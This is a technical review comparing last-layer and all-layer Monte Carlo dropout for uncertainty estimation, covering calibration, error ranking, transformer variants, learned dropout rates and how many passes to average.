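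These Brier scores are close partly because the task had become so hard. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a model that always predicted that frequency would have a Brier score of about 0.375. At the median level of shift, all the networks scored close to that. NLL separated them more clearly, at 0.788 without dropout, 0.600 with last-layer dropout and 0.577 with all-layer dropout. Last-layer dropout probably helped by removing some of the most confident mistakes. Here it achieved most of the benefit of all-layer dropout on NLL, but not on ECE, where the medians were 0.097 without dropout, 0.100 with last-layer dropout and 0.085 with all-layer dropout.

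For inputs that belong to no training class, the evidence mostly favours masks in more than one layer. In the text experiment, a recurrent network with 32 units was trained to classify posts from ten newsgroups. All-layer dropout applied masks at p = 0.1 to both the recurrent layer and the dense layer, with only five passes. The two placements behaved similarly on posts from the training newsgroups. On posts from ten other newsgroups and sentences from an unrelated collection of text, last-layer dropout gave less uncertain predictions than all-layer dropout and made more high-confidence errors than the plain network.

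An experiment on bacterial DNA gives a narrower comparison, because the two versions differed by only one dropout mask. The network had a convolutional layer, a pooling layer, a dense layer and a final linear layer. Last-layer dropout had one mask, after the dense layer, and the other version added a second after the pooling layer, both at p = 0.2. Ovadia and colleagues trained the network on ten classes of bacteria and added 60 unfamiliar classes at test time. Accuracy on the familiar classes was about 80% for all the methods. The version with two masks was better than last-layer dropout at being confident only when it was right, and last-layer dropout did about as well as no dropout. The ensemble did best, but even its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right less than 65% of the time on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar classes.

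Brosse and colleagues instead trained each network on half the classes of a dataset and treated the other half as unfamiliar. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | No dropout | Last-layer dropout | All-layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.886 | 0.916 | 0.940 |
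| CIFAR-10 | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.715 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

All-layer dropout did better on all three datasets, including the two where it had ranked errors worse. The margins on CIFAR are small, and each figure uses whichever of two or three confidence scores gave the best test result. On CIFAR-100, the best score for all-layer dropout was the entropy of the votes. With the standard deviation across passes instead, its AUROC was 0.658, well below that of the network without dropout. Brosse and colleagues conclude that the two placements perform comparably, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and a little cautious for MNIST.

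### Four placements on driving scenes

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, studied options between dropout in all layers and dropout in only the last. Their task was a simplified form of object detection. They cropped images with one main object each from driving scenes, and trained separate networks to classify the object and to draw a box around it. The training set had about 25,000 crops in seven classes, including cars, pedestrians and traffic lights.

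Each network consisted of a pretrained-style image backbone, which extracts features, and a head with two hidden layers of 128 units. They used three backbones: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They tried four placements, with 20 passes each, and tuned the dropout rate separately for each. The rates for classification were:

| Placement | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
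|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Once, directly after the backbone | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Throughout the head | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Throughout the head and backbone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search chose the lowest rate for all-layer dropout with every backbone. This agrees with the earlier argument that noise from many masks adds up. It also means that using p = 0.5 in every layer poorly represents how a careful user would set up all-layer dropout.

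On ordinary test images, accuracy differed only slightly between placements. Last-layer dropout was often a little below the network without dropout. All-layer dropout improved the ECE and Brier score for EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but not for ResNet-50. Exact figures exist only for all-layer dropout with ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Test images | Accuracy: none / all-layer / ensemble of five | Brier score: none / all-layer / ensemble of five |
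|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 / 95.4 / 96.1% | 0.082 / 0.072 / 0.062 |
| Real snow and rain | 92.8 / 93.6 / 95.7% | 0.110 / 0.094 / 0.065 |
| Simulated light rain | 85.0 / 85.4 / 88.1% | 0.206 / 0.200 / 0.169 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 83.0 / 81.6 / 84.2% | 0.246 / 0.256 / 0.217 |
| Simulated heavy rain | 72.9 / 69.7 / 77.5% | 0.371 / 0.388 / 0.306 |
| Unusual vehicles and postures | 89.5 / 85.4 / 91.3% | 0.175 / 0.238 / 0.136 |

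All-layer dropout was slightly more accurate on ordinary images and under mild distortion, but less accurate under severe distortion. The gain of 0.6 points on the 4,867 ordinary images is within sampling error, while the loss of 3.2 points in heavy rain is probably too large to be explained by it. The biggest loss, 4.1 points, was on unusual objects such as concrete mixers and seated people, but that set has only 438 images. Diet and colleagues describe a slight improvement in most conditions apart from heavy rain and heavy fog, but this description omits the loss on unusual objects. The ensemble was the most accurate in every row.

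Comparisons of the other placements under distortion appear only in plots, again for ConvNeXt-Tiny. For naming objects, a single mask directly after the backbone did best in most conditions, but last-layer dropout was more accurate on the unusual objects. Masks throughout the head could do considerably worse than the single mask, especially in rain.

The variants ranked differently at predicting bounding boxes. A single dropout mask after the backbone made the uncertainty estimates much worse. Masks throughout the head did as well as masks throughout the network, with less computation. Last-layer dropout had better calibrated uncertainty than all-layer dropout but predicted less accurate boxes in most conditions. On ordinary images, the average intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes was 0.857 with all-layer dropout and 0.858 without dropout. In heavy rain, it fell to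 0.739 with all-layer dropout and 0.769 without.

From this, Diet and colleagues propose that dropout belongs in the layers that the expected distortion affects, which are near the features for rain and near the output for unusual objects. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one backbone and they report repeated training runs only for the box networks. The dropout rate also varied with placement. The mask after the backbone had p = 0.15 when it was alone and p = 0.05 when it was one of several in the head, so the rate could explain part of the difference between those two placements. The proposal also doesn't explain why adding masks later in the head should do so much harm in rain.

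Their review of earlier work wrongly describes last-layer dropout as better calibrated under shift than full dropout in the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, an error readers may also meet elsewhere. Full dropout had the lower median ECE under shift on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the advertising data.

### How much the size of the spread depends on placement

Saran and colleagues measure how much uncertainty each dropout placement produces in the same trained network, which the older studies leave out. Their score is the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across passes.

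| Data and dropout rate | Median spread, last layer only | Median spread, all masks | Predictions with no spread at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated DNA, p = 0.25 | 0.000018 | 0.0035 | 9.6% against 1.0% |
| Real RNA, p = 0.25 | 0.0000029 | 0.000015 | 10.3% against 6.9% |
| Cell types, p = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0% in both |

Turning on the earlier dropout masks multiplied the median spread by about 190 on the simulated DNA, 5 on the RNA and 1.5 on the cell types. The cell-type classifier has ten units per layer, so dropping one of the last ten features already changes a prediction a lot. The other networks have 250 features before the final layer, and when predictions are confident, the softmax flattens the remaining variation. Dropout placement alone doesn't seem to predict the size of the spread.

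A small spread can still be informative. Saran and colleagues retrained the DNA networks after swapping half the labels of two proteins. The median spread for those proteins rose about 37-fold with all masks on and nearly 3,000-fold with only the last one, and it rose in all five seeds in both cases. The larger ratio does not make the last-layer spread a better signal, because that spread started near zero. The results do show that a fixed threshold such as 0.1 could miss nearly all of the last-layer uncertainty, even when the spread responds to the swapped labels.

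Too much dropout noise can also obscure real changes in uncertainty. With all masks on at p = 0.5, the median spread on the original DNA data was 0.16, and predictions were uncertain for every sequence. Swapping the labels then raised the spread by only about 50%. In the cell-type data, removing most of a type's training examples did not consistently increase uncertainty about that type in any configuration.

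The study is well suited to isolating the effect of sampling because it holds the weights fixed and repeats everything over five seeds. It compares the placements by accuracy and the size of the spread but gives no AURC or ECE for each placement, so it does not show which ranks errors better or is better calibrated.

### Other recent comparisons

Several other recent papers vary the placement of dropout without directly comparing the two standard variants. Fernandez Sarmiento moved a block of three masked layers, at p = 0.2, through a six-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The average test loss was 1.82 with the masks in the first three layers and 3.62 with them in the last three, and the loss rose with every step towards the output in all five training runs. This suggests that masks near the output are not always the safe choice. However, the experiment concerns dropout as a training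 method, and it masks three layers rather than placing a single mask before the final one.

*Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) reports that applying masks after every activation had minimal impact on the quality of predicted particle paths, but it used a dropout rate of only 0.001. In medical image segmentation, *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (2025) found that the best rate depended on the placement. For liver tumours, higher rates worked better in the encoder and lower rates in the decoder. Comparing placements at a single rate can therefore favour one by accident.

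*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares random layers in the early and late parts of a network's blocks. Its averages exclude configurations whose performance collapsed. That is reasonable for a user who would never deploy those configurations, but it means the averages don't show how often a placement fails.

### The comparisons side by side

The table shows the change from last-layer to all-layer dropout unless otherwise noted. Scores from before 2021 come from networks that are small or weak by current standards, so the direction of a change is more useful than the absolute values. The first two rows are the LeNet and Bayesian SegNet experiments, which did not measure how the quality of uncertainty estimates varied with dropout placement.

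| Study | Network and data | Placement | Change in accuracy | Change in uncertainty quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gal and Ghahramani | LeNet; MNIST and CIFAR-10 | After every layer, against fully connected layers only; p = 0.5 | Lower error with averaging over masks (plotted) | Not scored |
| Kendall and colleagues | SegNet-Basic; street scenes | After every unit, against the last decoder unit only; p = 0.5 | Global −4.4 points; class average +6.2; IoU +7.2 | Not scored |
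| Brosse and colleagues | Fully connected; MNIST | Every dense layer, against the last | +0.4 points | AURC 45% lower; unfamiliar classes easier to detect |
| Brosse and colleagues | VGG-16; CIFAR-10 | After pooling and before dense layers, against the last layer | −0.4 points | AURC 9% higher; detection about equal |
| Brosse and colleagues | VGG-16; CIFAR-100 | Same | −0.5 points | AURC 5% higher; detection slightly better |
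| Ovadia and colleagues | ResNet-20; corrupted CIFAR-10 | Before every layer except on the raw input, against the last | Plotted only | Brier 0.416 to 0.349; ECE 0.136 to 0.034 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | ResNet-50; corrupted ImageNet | "Dropout" against last layer; exact positions not stated | Plotted only | Brier 0.723 to 0.754; ECE 0.071 to 0.043 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Three hidden layers; shifted advertising data | "Dropout" against last layer; exact positions not stated | Plotted only | Brier 0.379 to 0.373; ECE 0.100 to 0.085 |
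| Ovadia and colleagues | Convolutional; bacterial DNA | Two masks, against the last one only | About 80% for both | Better on unfamiliar classes (plotted) |
| Diet and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny; driving scenes | Head and backbone, against no dropout | +0.6 points on ordinary images; −3.2 in heavy rain | Brier 0.082 to 0.072 on ordinary images; 0.371 to 0.388 in heavy rain |
| Saran and colleagues | Convolutional; simulated DNA | Three masks on at test time, against the last one only | −0.1 points | Spread about 190 times larger; quality not scored |
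| Saran and colleagues | Convolutional; real RNA | Same | None | Spread about 5 times larger; quality not scored |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* | Encoder–decoder; image segmentation | After each encoder block, against the final layer only | Not given | Error detection 0.77 to 0.72 |

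## Does the pattern hold in transformers and other recent networks?

In fine-tuned text transformers, last-layer dropout again changes almost nothing, but all-layer dropout ranks errors better than a single deterministic pass, which it did not do for VGG-16 on CIFAR. The clearest evidence comes from a 2021 study of two text classifiers. Studies of newer models mostly vary the dropout rate or the component that dropout acts on, often without a last-layer version for comparison.

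### Where dropout sits in a transformer

A transformer turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has two parts. The attention part computes a weighted average of information from the other tokens, and the feed-forward part applies a small network to each token separately. Both parts are residual branches, which means that they add their output to their input. A classifier has a head at the end that turns the final features into class scores. Leaving out normalisation, the usual masks are:

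```
Whole network:  tokens → embeddings → MASK → block 1 → … → block 12
                       → head: MASK → final weights → softmax

One block:      x → attention (MASK on attention weights) → MASK → add x
                  → feed-forward → MASK → add its input
```

*Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of dropout in BERT, an early and widely used text transformer. Hidden dropout removes entries of the hidden vectors, and attention dropout removes attention weights. Suppose a token's attention weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and those tokens' values for some feature are 1, 0 and 0. The output without dropout is 0.7. With attention dropout at p = 0.1, the output is 0 in a tenth of the passes and 0.78 in the rest.

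Attention dropout doesn't fit the variational derivation directly, because attention weights are not trained parameters. The network computes them afresh from each input.

In a transformer, "all layers" usually means every dropout layer already in the design. Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, count 37 such layers in the body of ELECTRA-base, a successor to BERT. That matches three in each of 12 blocks and one after the embeddings. Even with all of them on, some weight matrices receive unmasked features, so this setup does not meet the strict definition of all-layer dropout. "Last layer" means the same as before.

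### The two placements in text classifiers

Shelmanov and colleagues fine-tuned ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT (66 million). The models had to classify whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2, with only 2% of the data), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). At test time, they ran 20 passes at p = 0.1, with either all the dropout masks on or only the last one.

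The table shows how well each uncertainty score picks out wrong predictions, measured as the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The first row gives this probability for a single deterministic pass, and the other rows give the change from it.

| Placement and uncertainty score | ELECTRA: SST-2 / MRPC / CoLA | DistilBERT: SST-2 / MRPC / CoLA |
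|---|---|---|
| No dropout, highest probability | 79.7 / 78.6 / 78.7 | 76.6 / 76.6 / 73.0 |
| Last-layer, highest averaged probability | −0.1 / −0.5 / −0.1 | 0.0 / −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Last-layer, variance across passes | −1.9 / −3.0 / −1.4 | −0.5 / −0.6 / −0.2 |
| Last-layer, mutual information | −5.0 / −5.6 / −3.9 | −1.7 / −1.6 / −1.1 |
| All-layer, highest averaged probability | +3.2 / +5.5 / +3.2 | +0.6 / +2.1 / +1.4 |
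| All-layer, variance across passes | +4.7 / +7.2 / +2.9 | +2.0 / +2.4 / +1.3 |
| All-layer, mutual information | +5.2 / +7.5 / +2.8 | +2.3 / +2.4 / +1.1 |

The near-zero changes for last-layer dropout with the averaged probability match the theory, because with two classes averaging mostly lowers confidence without changing how the cases rank. Shelmanov and colleagues write that last-layer dropout always made error detection worse, but with the averaged probability only one change is larger than its standard deviation.

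The other two last-layer scores did worse. One likely reason is sampling noise. A variance estimated from 20 roughly normal draws is typically off by about a third, which is enough to change the ranking of cases with similar spreads.

With all dropout masks on, mutual information and variance beat the averaged probability on SST-2 and MRPC. In Brosse and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation across passes never beat it. The difference may come from training, since ELECTRA and DistilBERT have built-in dropout layers, whereas Brosse and colleagues added masks to already trained networks and then trained them further.

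Shelmanov and colleagues do not report accuracy for the averaged predictions, so their results cannot show whether all-layer dropout made the classifiers less accurate at p = 0.1. They do note that rates above 0.1 made error detection worse because the model deteriorated.

The better ranking took much longer to compute. Processing the SST-2 test sentences with ELECTRA took 3.07 seconds with one deterministic pass, 3.17 seconds with last-layer dropout and 65.5 seconds with all-layer dropout.

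### Choosing more varied masks for the last layer

Ordinary masks drop units independently, so two passes may keep different copies of the same information and give nearly the same answer. Shelmanov and colleagues also tried a determinantal point process, which favours sets of units that are only weakly correlated. If C is the matrix of correlations between units on the training data, the probability of keeping exactly the set S is

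det(C_S) / det(C + I)

where C_S contains only the rows and columns for S. Take two units with a correlation of 0.9. The process keeps both with probability 0.19 / 3.19 = 0.06, either one alone with probability 0.31, and neither with probability 0.31. With uncorrelated units, all four outcomes have probability 0.25. To avoid dropping too many units, Shelmanov and colleagues average several such masks into one.

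Using these masks in the last layer of ELECTRA improved error detection by up to 3.2 points on SST-2 and 2.1 on MRPC, but not on CoLA. The standard deviations were about as large as the gains. Last-layer dropout's weakness may therefore come partly from the kind of mask, but all-layer dropout still did better on every task.

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) took up this idea and added a step that selects varied masks from a larger pool. Because of the 2021 result, they ran ordinary MC dropout only with all masks on. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA, with standard deviations over six runs. They computed the area from a cumulative sum of errors, so the scale differs from that of the AURC values for image networks, but lower is still better.

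| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, highest probability | 22.3 ± 8.1 | 17.9 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 3.7 |
| Last-layer dropout with varied masks | 21.8 ± 7.7 | 17.6 ± 3.0 | 47.9 ± 5.5 |
| All-layer MC dropout | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 12.1 ± 1.3 | 43.7 ± 4.3 |
| One pass, trained with a penalty on confident errors | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 14.6 ± 2.1 | 57.0 ± 9.7 |
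| One pass, distance from the training data | 13.4 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 1.3 | 40.1 ± 3.6 |

All-layer dropout clearly improved on the plain softmax, but methods that need less computation did about as well or better. The penalty on confident errors improved results almost as much on MRPC and SST-2 with a single pass, though it did worse than the plain softmax on CoLA. The distance method, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class, had a better average than all-layer dropout on all three tasks.

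Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested name labelling in news text. All-layer dropout lowered the score from 18.8 to 15.8 when they judged whole sentences, but made no real difference when they judged single tokens (6.08 against 6.04).

*Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (2024) applies dropout in every layer of a transformer that classifies variable stars, including the attention blocks. The stated reason is to capture uncertainty "at multiple levels of abstraction". As a compromise, *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) stores an intermediate representation and reruns only the later part of the network.

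### Attention and feed-forward masks

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, varied the two kinds of dropout separately in 19 transformers with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned each on 800 examples and tested it on 200. Half the examples asked whether an answer to a factual question was right, and half whether a continuation of an everyday scene was right. These are the average accuracies across the 19 models:

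| Attention rate / feed-forward rate | Factual questions | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

A high dropout rate in either component nearly wiped out performance on the factual questions, and dropout in the feed-forward component did somewhat more damage. Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout disrupts memory but leaves reasoning largely intact. The table doesn't support the claim about reasoning, because guessing would score 50% on the everyday scenes and the models, on average, did no better than that even without dropout.

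They also report that 10 of the 19 models were less accurate with both rates at 0.1 than without dropout. These figures are average accuracies of single random passes. MC dropout averages the probabilities across passes before choosing a class, which can recover much of the lost accuracy, as it did in LeNet.

The largest losses are also hard to attribute to dropout. One RoBERTa model, already specialised in question answering, fell from 73.5% to 49.7% at a dropout rate that is normal in training. The five largest drops add up to about 60 percentage points, but the average over all 19 models fell by only 1.4 points, or about 27 in total. The other 14 models must therefore have gained about 33 points between them, and random masks alone would not normally improve single passes. Something else, such as separate fine-tuning runs, may have differed between the settings. The study did not test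 dropout in the last layer only.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares dropout in the attention and feed-forward layers of Llama-8B for a different purpose. It uses dropout to make the model artificially uncertain, then trains small classifiers, called probes, to recognise uncertainty from the model's internal features. Dropout in the attention layers worked much better than in the feed-forward layers for probes that used features from before the answer, and slightly better for those that used features from after it. The proposed explanation is that noise nearer the input goes through a larger amount of normal processing. This can explain only part of the difference, since attention and feed-forward layers alternate through the network.

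*UAT-LITE* (2026) uses test-time dropout rates of 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for feed-forward layers. It averages logits instead of probabilities. If only the last layer were masked, this average would converge to the deterministic prediction as the number of passes grew, so the method depends on masks in earlier layers.

### Language models trained without dropout

Many large language models were trained without the dropout masks that MC dropout would apply. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists a dropout rate of 0.1 for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and no reported use of dropout for the LLaMA models. The reason is that large models usually train on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

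Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout in the attention and feed-forward parts. The models without dropout predicted text better, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and did marginally better on a test of logical inference. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also did worse than using none.

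They also found it easier to change individual facts in the models trained without dropout, at least with one of two editing methods. They hypothesize that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a model trained without dropout has less of the redundancy that protects predictions from the random masks that dropout injection applies at test time.

Whether a model is prepared for dropout masks depends on its fine-tuning as well as its pretraining. Liu and colleagues, for example, turned dropout on for fine-tuning even in models pretrained without it, because fine-tuning passes over the same data repeatedly.

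*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) used MC dropout on several families of language models, with attention dropout set to 0.1 because some of the models come with it disabled. A small model learns to imitate a larger one but skips a batch when the larger model is unusually uncertain and the smaller one is not. Uncertainty is measured by mutual information, and each model is compared only with its own past values. Skipping these batches improved several existing training methods, which suggests that the spread of predictions across dropout masks is somewhat informative, even if its absolute size means little. The study did not set out to compare dropout placements.

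Low-rank adapters raise a further question about what "all layers" means. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices B and A. Dropout usually acts only on the input to the correction:

output = Wh + BA(z ∘ h)

where h is the vector of features and z the mask. The frozen part Wh is the same on every pass. Even with such a mask in every layer, the direct noise is limited by the size of the correction, so a lightly fine-tuned model could show little spread however uncertain its pretrained weights should be.

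### Dropping whole residual blocks

Recent residual networks often use stochastic depth in training, which drops an entire residual branch instead of single units. A block with input x and branch F then computes

x + b F(x) / (1 − p)

where b is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* keeps this switched on at test time and averages the passes. The Bayesian argument is the same as for dropout, with one random switch per block. The paper acknowledges that the KL divergence is ill-posed here too and uses weight decay in its place.

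The experiments compare stochastic depth with MC dropout in three object detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx) on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. All three started from pretrained weights and were trained further with the random layers on. With too little of this training, the models tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01, much like the crowd-counting network with injected dropout.

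For each method, the paper selects the setting that best balances detection accuracy, measured by mean average precision (mAP), with error ranking. The ranking score is the average accuracy as the system rejects a growing number of uncertain detections. Higher is better for both measures.

| Detector | Method | Random layers and rate | mAP | Ranking | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | All adapted layers, 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.680 | 0.213 |
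| | Stochastic depth | Layer 4, 0.10 | 0.266 | 0.741 | 0.247 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | Last 15 layers, 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.668 | 0.060 |
| | Stochastic depth | First 15 layers, 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.778 | 0.035 |
| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | Last six layers, 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.726 | 0.088 |
| | Stochastic depth | Last six layers, 0.20 | 0.463 | 0.784 | 0.073 |

Stochastic depth ranked errors better in all three detectors but was slightly less accurate. The comparison is fair only for RT-DETRx, where both methods used the same layers, rate, number of passes and confidence threshold. The threshold differed in the other two detectors, and the paper identifies it as the main influence on the trade-off between accuracy and ranking. The tables include no deterministic run, so they don't show whether either method reduced accuracy.

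The best placement depended on the detector. The paper's supplement compares MC dropout in the first and last halves of the adapted blocks, averaged over the settings that worked acceptably. In RT-DETRx, the last half had better ranking (0.818 against 0.731) and ECE (0.077 against 0.109). In YOLOv8x, the last half had better ranking (0.781 against 0.757) but slightly worse ECE. In Faster R-CNN, the first half was slightly better on both. RT-DETRx is a transformer-based detector, but its dropout layers were in the backbone that extracts image features, so these results provide little evidence about dropout in attention.

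### A low rate in every block

*Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* gives a recent example in which dropout at many layers did no evident harm. The network is small and convolutional, with four blocks and about 122,000 parameters. The dropout version applies a mask after every batch normalisation layer. The researchers chose a dropout rate of 12.5%, from the 8% to 18% range in which accuracy peaked.

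Over three training runs, the network with MC dropout and 100 passes averaged was more accurate than the same network without dropout. Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.6% on real spectra in 13 classes and from 92.8% to 93.9% on simulated spectra in ten. The plain network overfitted after about 30 rounds of training, and dropout largely prevented this, so better training may explain the whole gain. The comparison did not include a deterministic pass through the dropout-trained network, so the contribution of averaging is unknown.

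According to the abstract, MC dropout gives well-calibrated uncertainties, but the reported calibration error was no better with dropout than without it (1.80% with and 1.78% without on the real spectra, 1.87% and 1.82% on the simulated ones). The printed formula also differs from the usual ECE because it averages the gap between confidence and outcome case by case, so even perfectly calibrated predictions would not score zero. Predictions at 70% confidence that are right 70% of the time would score 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The study gives good evidence that a low, tuned dropout rate throughout a small network can raise accuracy, but little evidence about calibration, and it did not test last-layer dropout.

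## How should placement, rate and number of passes be chosen?

No published result shows where to put dropout masks in a new network, because they improve accuracy and calibration with some datasets and architectures and worsen them with others. Users therefore have to compare placements on their own data. A proper comparison takes a lot of training, mostly because the dropout rate has to be tuned separately for each placement.

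### A procedure for comparing placements

1. Train the network without dropout. From the same weights, make a second baseline by temperature scaling.
2. Train one version with a last-layer mask and one with masks further back, either in every layer or in part of the network. Record the exact position of each mask.
3. For each version, try several dropout rates and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on validation data, using the average over passes.
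4. Retrain every version at its chosen setting from several random seeds.
5. Test each dropout network with a deterministic pass and again with MC averaging.
6. Report accuracy, NLL or the Brier score, and ECE, on ordinary test data and on shifted data that played no part in the tuning.

The temperature-scaled baseline shows whether a last-layer mask does more than soften confidence.

Step 3 uses log-likelihood, as Ovadia and colleagues did, because choosing by accuracy can give a different rate. *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020) tried five rates from 0.05 to 0.4 in networks with dropout after each encoder and decoder block. Labelling performance was best at p = 0.1 and NLL at p = 0.2. Roads and cars made up most of the points and so dominated the overall NLL, but for most other classes NLL kept falling as the rate rose.

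Several seeds are necessary because the differences in accuracy are small. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With five runs of each version, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions is about ±0.44 points, so a true gap of half a point would be barely detectable.

Some systems hand doubtful cases to a person or a safe fallback. Weiss and Tonella (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy then matters only on the cases the system accepts. For such a system, the report should also include AURC or the accuracy at the intended refusal rate.

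### Why one shared rate is unfair

One mask adds a relative variance of p/(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5. If ten such masks contributed equally and their variances added up, the total would be 10, and each mask would need a rate of only 0.09 to bring it back to 1. This sum is rough because real networks reshape the noise between layers. If both versions share a rate, 0.5 can add too much noise to the all-layer version, while 0.05 leaves the last-layer version with hardly any. In their search, Diet and colleagues chose 0.20 for last-layer dropout in ResNet-50 and 0.05 for dropout throughout.

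Different parts of a network can also need different dropout rates. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which estimates the relative position and orientation of sensors, settled on 0.25 for the backbone and 0.05 or 0.10 for the head, depending on the dataset.

When the versions are tuned separately, they differ in rate as well as placement, so the result doesn't show why one did better. It does show how well each placement works when set up with care, which is what the user wants to know. Plotting the scores at every rate tried would help explain the difference.

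Searching for a dropout rate also weakens MC dropout's reputation for needing little compute to train. Trying six rates for one placement takes more training runs than an ensemble of five networks.

### Letting training choose the rate

Five candidate rates and 20 masked layers give about 10¹⁴ combinations of layer-specific rates. Concrete Dropout, the method of Gal and colleagues, avoids searching them by training each layer's rate as another parameter.

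An ordinary mask gives no usable gradient for this. Each entry is 0 or 1, and a tiny change in p leaves nearly every draw exactly as it was. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the on-off draw with a smooth one:

d = σ( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function and t is a temperature, 0.1 in their code. The feature is multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − p), so d near 1 means "dropped". Take p = 0.2. A draw of u = 0.5 gives d of about 0.000001, which keeps the feature, and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997, which drops it. Near the boundary the mask is partial: u = 0.79 gives 0.35. About 85% of draws land within 0.01 of 0 or 1, yet d now changes smoothly with p, so backpropagation can adjust the rate.

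The objective needs one more term. For each masked layer, the KL divergence from the prior is, up to a constant,

l²(1 − p)‖M‖²/2 − K H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where K is the number of units under the mask. The entropy H(p) is the part that ordinary dropout training can ignore, because it doesn't depend on the weights. It is largest at p = 0.5 and so pulls the rate upwards, while the likelihood usually pulls it down, since noise makes the data harder to fit.

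The dropout rate p can fall as training data accumulate, because the KL term in the loss is divided by the number of examples N. For a layer of 512 units, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the per-example loss by 512 × 0.368 / N through the entropy term. This increase is 0.19 with 1,000 examples and 0.003 with 60,000.

In a test on noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates did fall, from near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The depth pattern was less uniform:

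- In small regression networks, the rate on the input always fell to essentially zero.
- In a fully connected network on MNIST with three hidden layers of 512 units, the rates in the first two layers reached zero as the training set grew. The rates nearer the output changed relatively little.
- In a DenseNet that labels street scenes, the second and last layers kept the higher rates, and the first and middle layers became nearly deterministic.

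The MNIST result gives some support for late masks. But the early dropout rates vanished only when the dataset was large relative to the network, so removing early masks in advance could be a mistake on a small dataset. The DenseNet pattern conflicts with the Bayesian SegNet result, where masks in the middle worked best.

The gains from learned rates over a well-chosen fixed rate were small. On street scenes, intersection over union (IoU) was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with MC dropout at p = 0.2 and 67.4% with learned rates. Test log-likelihood was better with learned rates than with hand-tuned dropout on four of nine regression datasets, worse on four and about the same on one. The user must also set the prior length-scale, which Gal and colleagues chose by hand for each regression dataset. The main benefit of learning the rates is fewer training runs. The method is a sensible extra candidate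 in step 3, but the choice should still be based on validation scores, because the variational bound has not always tracked performance on test data.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose one output has standard deviation s across masks. The passes are independent, so the variance of their average is the sum of T variances divided by T²:

Var[f̄] = T s² / T² = s²/T

The sampling error of the average is therefore s/√T. If a class probability has s = 0.1, the error is 0.045 with 5 passes, 0.022 with 20 and 0.011 with 80. Halving the error takes four times as many passes.

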